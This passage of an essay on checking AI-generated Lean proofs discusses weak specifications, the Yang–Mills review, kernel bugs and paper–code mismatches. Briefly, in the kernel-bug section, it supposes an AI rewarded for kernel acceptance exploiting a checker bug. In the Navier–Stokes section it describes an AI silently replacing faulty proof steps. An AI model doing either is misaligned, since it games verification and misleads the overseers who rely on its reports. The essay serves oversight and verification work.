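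Misstating a theorem can also make it false. Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the claim is false. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it would pass the kernel.

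A successful proof therefore gives good protection against mistakes that make a statement false but none against mistakes that make it too easy to prove, so an overseer should look hardest for the latter. Trying a few values often helps. For example, anyone who asked which two primes the altered Goldbach statement gives for 20 would see the problem at once.

### The Yang–Mills review

Yang–Mills theory is part of how physicists explain the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the quantum version of the theory without matter particles is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the material to five experts instead of publishing it. The physicist David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California chaired the group.

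In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a series of statements by the committee, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were checking two things. One was that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the other was that the formal version matched the written one. In their fourth statement, on 25 November, they explained that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

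OpenAI offered one formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the committee found the theorem "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

Proving that a sorting program always produces a list in the right order doesn't prove that it sorts correctly, because a program that always produces an empty list also meets that condition. A stronger condition would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. An existence theorem has the same weakness if it specifies too few properties, because something other than the intended object could have them all.

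No kernel could have found this problem, because the weaker theorem was also true. Finding it took people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, but they didn't need a published version of the written proof. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* on 12 November that the committee had affirmed the formal proof while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

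The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction depends on, which is another thing a kernel doesn't check.

### The dispute over withholding the proof

Many mathematicians objected to the secrecy. On 27 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a statement from AGMAI, a group that advises on AI-generated mathematics, requesting immediate release. AGMAI respected the scientists on the committee but argued that understanding should develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting because the formal proof was unfinished. That proof was now complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

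AGMAI surveyed mathematicians about how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), start from the long-standing rule that authors should understand their argument, verify it and take responsibility for it. An AI company can now announce a result even if nobody has done all three.

The formal proof went online on 10 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*), but part of the material was still missing. On 25 November, the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems.

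Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. They had not expected or asked for OpenAI's claim, and thought they were responsible for checking it before passing it on. The weak test and the missing credit persuaded them that a short, fixed delay is valuable, because it lets the material come out with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't be the one to set it, and promised not to delay any more releases before physicists had discussed the matter openly.

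Their findings are a good argument for having specialists check the statement but a weaker one for secrecy, because outsiders with the files might have found the same problems. In November 2026, while the committee was still withholding part of the material, Levent Alpöge published a 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of primes, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day.

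The Yang–Mills case is harder. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so volunteers could compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement people had examined long before. The Yang–Mills committee had to work out what the right statement was.

### Tests for AI-written Lean code

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Its models had worked on each result for an average of three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, is a guide to interpreting such material. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of those three included Lean code.

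Buzzard's guide lists questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought the code proved the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were finished.

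Comparing the statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but not when the definitions are missing from Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The file with the formal statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, but a person would need to check only the roughly 5,600 lines that contain the definitions that matter. Even so, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

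He considers the proof the strongest evidence so far that the statement is right. That makes sense for mistakes that would make the theorem false. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if the definition of some family were so broad that it included every group, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would pass. People checking those 5,600 lines should therefore look for definitions that are too broad.

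Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error. Checking this can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran it in an isolated environment because code from an AI could in theory delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

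A proof can compile even if it assumes something it should have proved. Lean's keyword *sorry* lets an author leave a gap to fill later, and authors can also add their own axioms. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, teaches students to have Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, which helps them tell a complete proof from one that depends on something unproved. A theorem can also state its assumptions openly, in the form "if this earlier result holds, then…". Someone then has to check that the earlier result exists and that the code states it correctly. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people need to verify its versions of such cited results and the statements of the theorems themselves.

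Buzzard stresses that many of OpenAI's papers have not yet gone through all the tests, but he has no reason to think they will fail.

### Errors in the kernel

The last thing to check is the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in the kernel.

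The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so a meaningless expression could get through. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. This is the worst kind of kernel bug, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it. Only code that bypasses Lean's usual first round of checks could trigger the bug, so an ordinary proof was unlikely to do so by accident. But an AI that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof might find a bug like this and use it, even if nobody intended it to.

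People who worry about kernel bugs can run the proof through a second, independent checker. Kumar's disproof got past one of these too, a program called nanoda. Nanoda correctly handled the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version he used had a different bug, and the disproof exploited both. Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug about a week before the report on Lean's kernel. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the exploit worked even with Comparator, part of the recommended way to validate proofs from untrusted sources.

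Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, De Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them. However, a later Lean release note describes another kernel bug for which nanoda also accepted the false proof.

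A second checker is worth having, but two checkers can fail together. An overseer with a lot at stake should have someone run current versions of several checkers, which mostly takes computer time. The kernel still needs the least human attention from any one overseer of anything on the list, because everyone who uses Lean relies on the same kernel, whereas each new theorem has its own statement and may need its own definitions.

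### When the paper and the code differ

Many readers want to know whether the written proof is right, not only whether the theorem is true. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a formal proof may not tell them. OpenAI had announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can *blow up*, or become infinite in a finite time. It published a written proof and a formal one, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two did not correspond. An AI that has to produce code the proof checker will accept can repair or replace a faulty step in the written proof without mentioning it.

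Faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, provably harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. The difficulty comes from ambiguous wording. This rules out an automatic translator that is right for every possible text, but a person can still compare a particular statement with its translation, or ask the author what an ambiguous phrase means.

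Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich has built HumanLean, a system to address mismatches between a paper and its code. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that the group found inconsistencies in publications from OpenAI and Axiom, and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs it audited. In several cases, the paper and the code used different methods. HumanLean aims to produce formal versions that people can read, with assumptions and cited results written out. The group used Lean to formalise nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches.

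Nine papers are too few to show that the problem is solved. About 13% of OpenAI's theorems with code had code that did not state the main theorem. If HumanLean made mistakes at the same rate, the chance of finding none in nine papers would still be 29% (0.87<sup>9</sup>). Readability may be the more useful feature, because it lets more people check the work. Vechev says there aren't enough experts to check the existing material, which is very hard to read.

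De Moura told reporters that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but that he is less concerned about differences in the steps of the proof, as long as the solution is correct. He also questioned whether another AI tool is the answer. His distinction seems right for an overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. But a team that plans to reuse a formula from the middle of the written proof also needs that formula to be correct, and the kernel may not have checked it.

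Others think something important is missing even when everything matches. In the Proofs and Prompts post, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he can't know they are true until he has studied them himself. In 1979, DeMillo and Lipton argued with Alan Perlis that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton describe OpenAI's release as industrial pollution, because it uses up human attention and leaves nobody with a better understanding.

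Attention is the scarce resource, and a kernel can't check whether the specification is the intended one. But "noise" is too harsh a word for theorems whose statements and proofs both check out. An engineer can safely use a true theorem without understanding why it is true, though someone who wants to extend the result or notice when it doesn't apply needs that understanding.

### Arguments with no agreed formal statement

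Most of the arguments an overseer sees are about policy, safety or evidence, and they have no formal statement that everyone accepts. Parts of them can still go into Lean. The filter memo's structure would look like this, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and *C* is the claim that the plant can switch:

(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ (P3a ∨ P3b)) → *C*.

If the overseer adds the four basic claims as assumptions, Lean will instantly confirm that *C* follows. The checking still takes two hours, because all four checks are about facts: what the laboratory measured, how much water flows through the plant, when the supplier delivers and how much old stock is left. The formula is also an assumption. In mathematics, someone could prove it from definitions, but here a person has to decide whether the claims are enough to establish *C*. If an AI wrote "or" where the memo needs "and", the kernel would still accept the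 formula.

To formalise the memo, someone would also have to define its terms. Suppose the filter is rated for 100 litres a second, and the plant's flow averages 80 but reaches 130 during heatwaves. If the formal version defines "flow" as the daily average, "flow never exceeds the rating" could be a true theorem about the plant's records even though the filter fails every summer. This is the same mistake as in the Goldbach example, but here no library has a standard definition of flow for the overseer to compare with the formal one.

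Partial formalisation helps more when an argument has many inferences and few factual premises, as in a long engineering calculation. The chain of 20 independent claims described earlier, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of holding. If 16 of the claims are inferences and a kernel verifies them, only the four factual premises remain in doubt, and the chance rises to 81%. If the formal version also needs two new definitions, each with a 95% chance of being faithful, the chance falls to 74%. People would then have to check the four premises and two definitions, which a computer could not check for them, instead of all 20 claims.

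In a policy dispute, people can disagree entirely over definitions. Two experts could define "safe enough" differently, and one could formally prove that a system is safe enough while the other proves that it isn't. Both proofs could be valid, and the kernel would accept them both. The overseer could at least see that the experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and could ask the people who would bear that risk.
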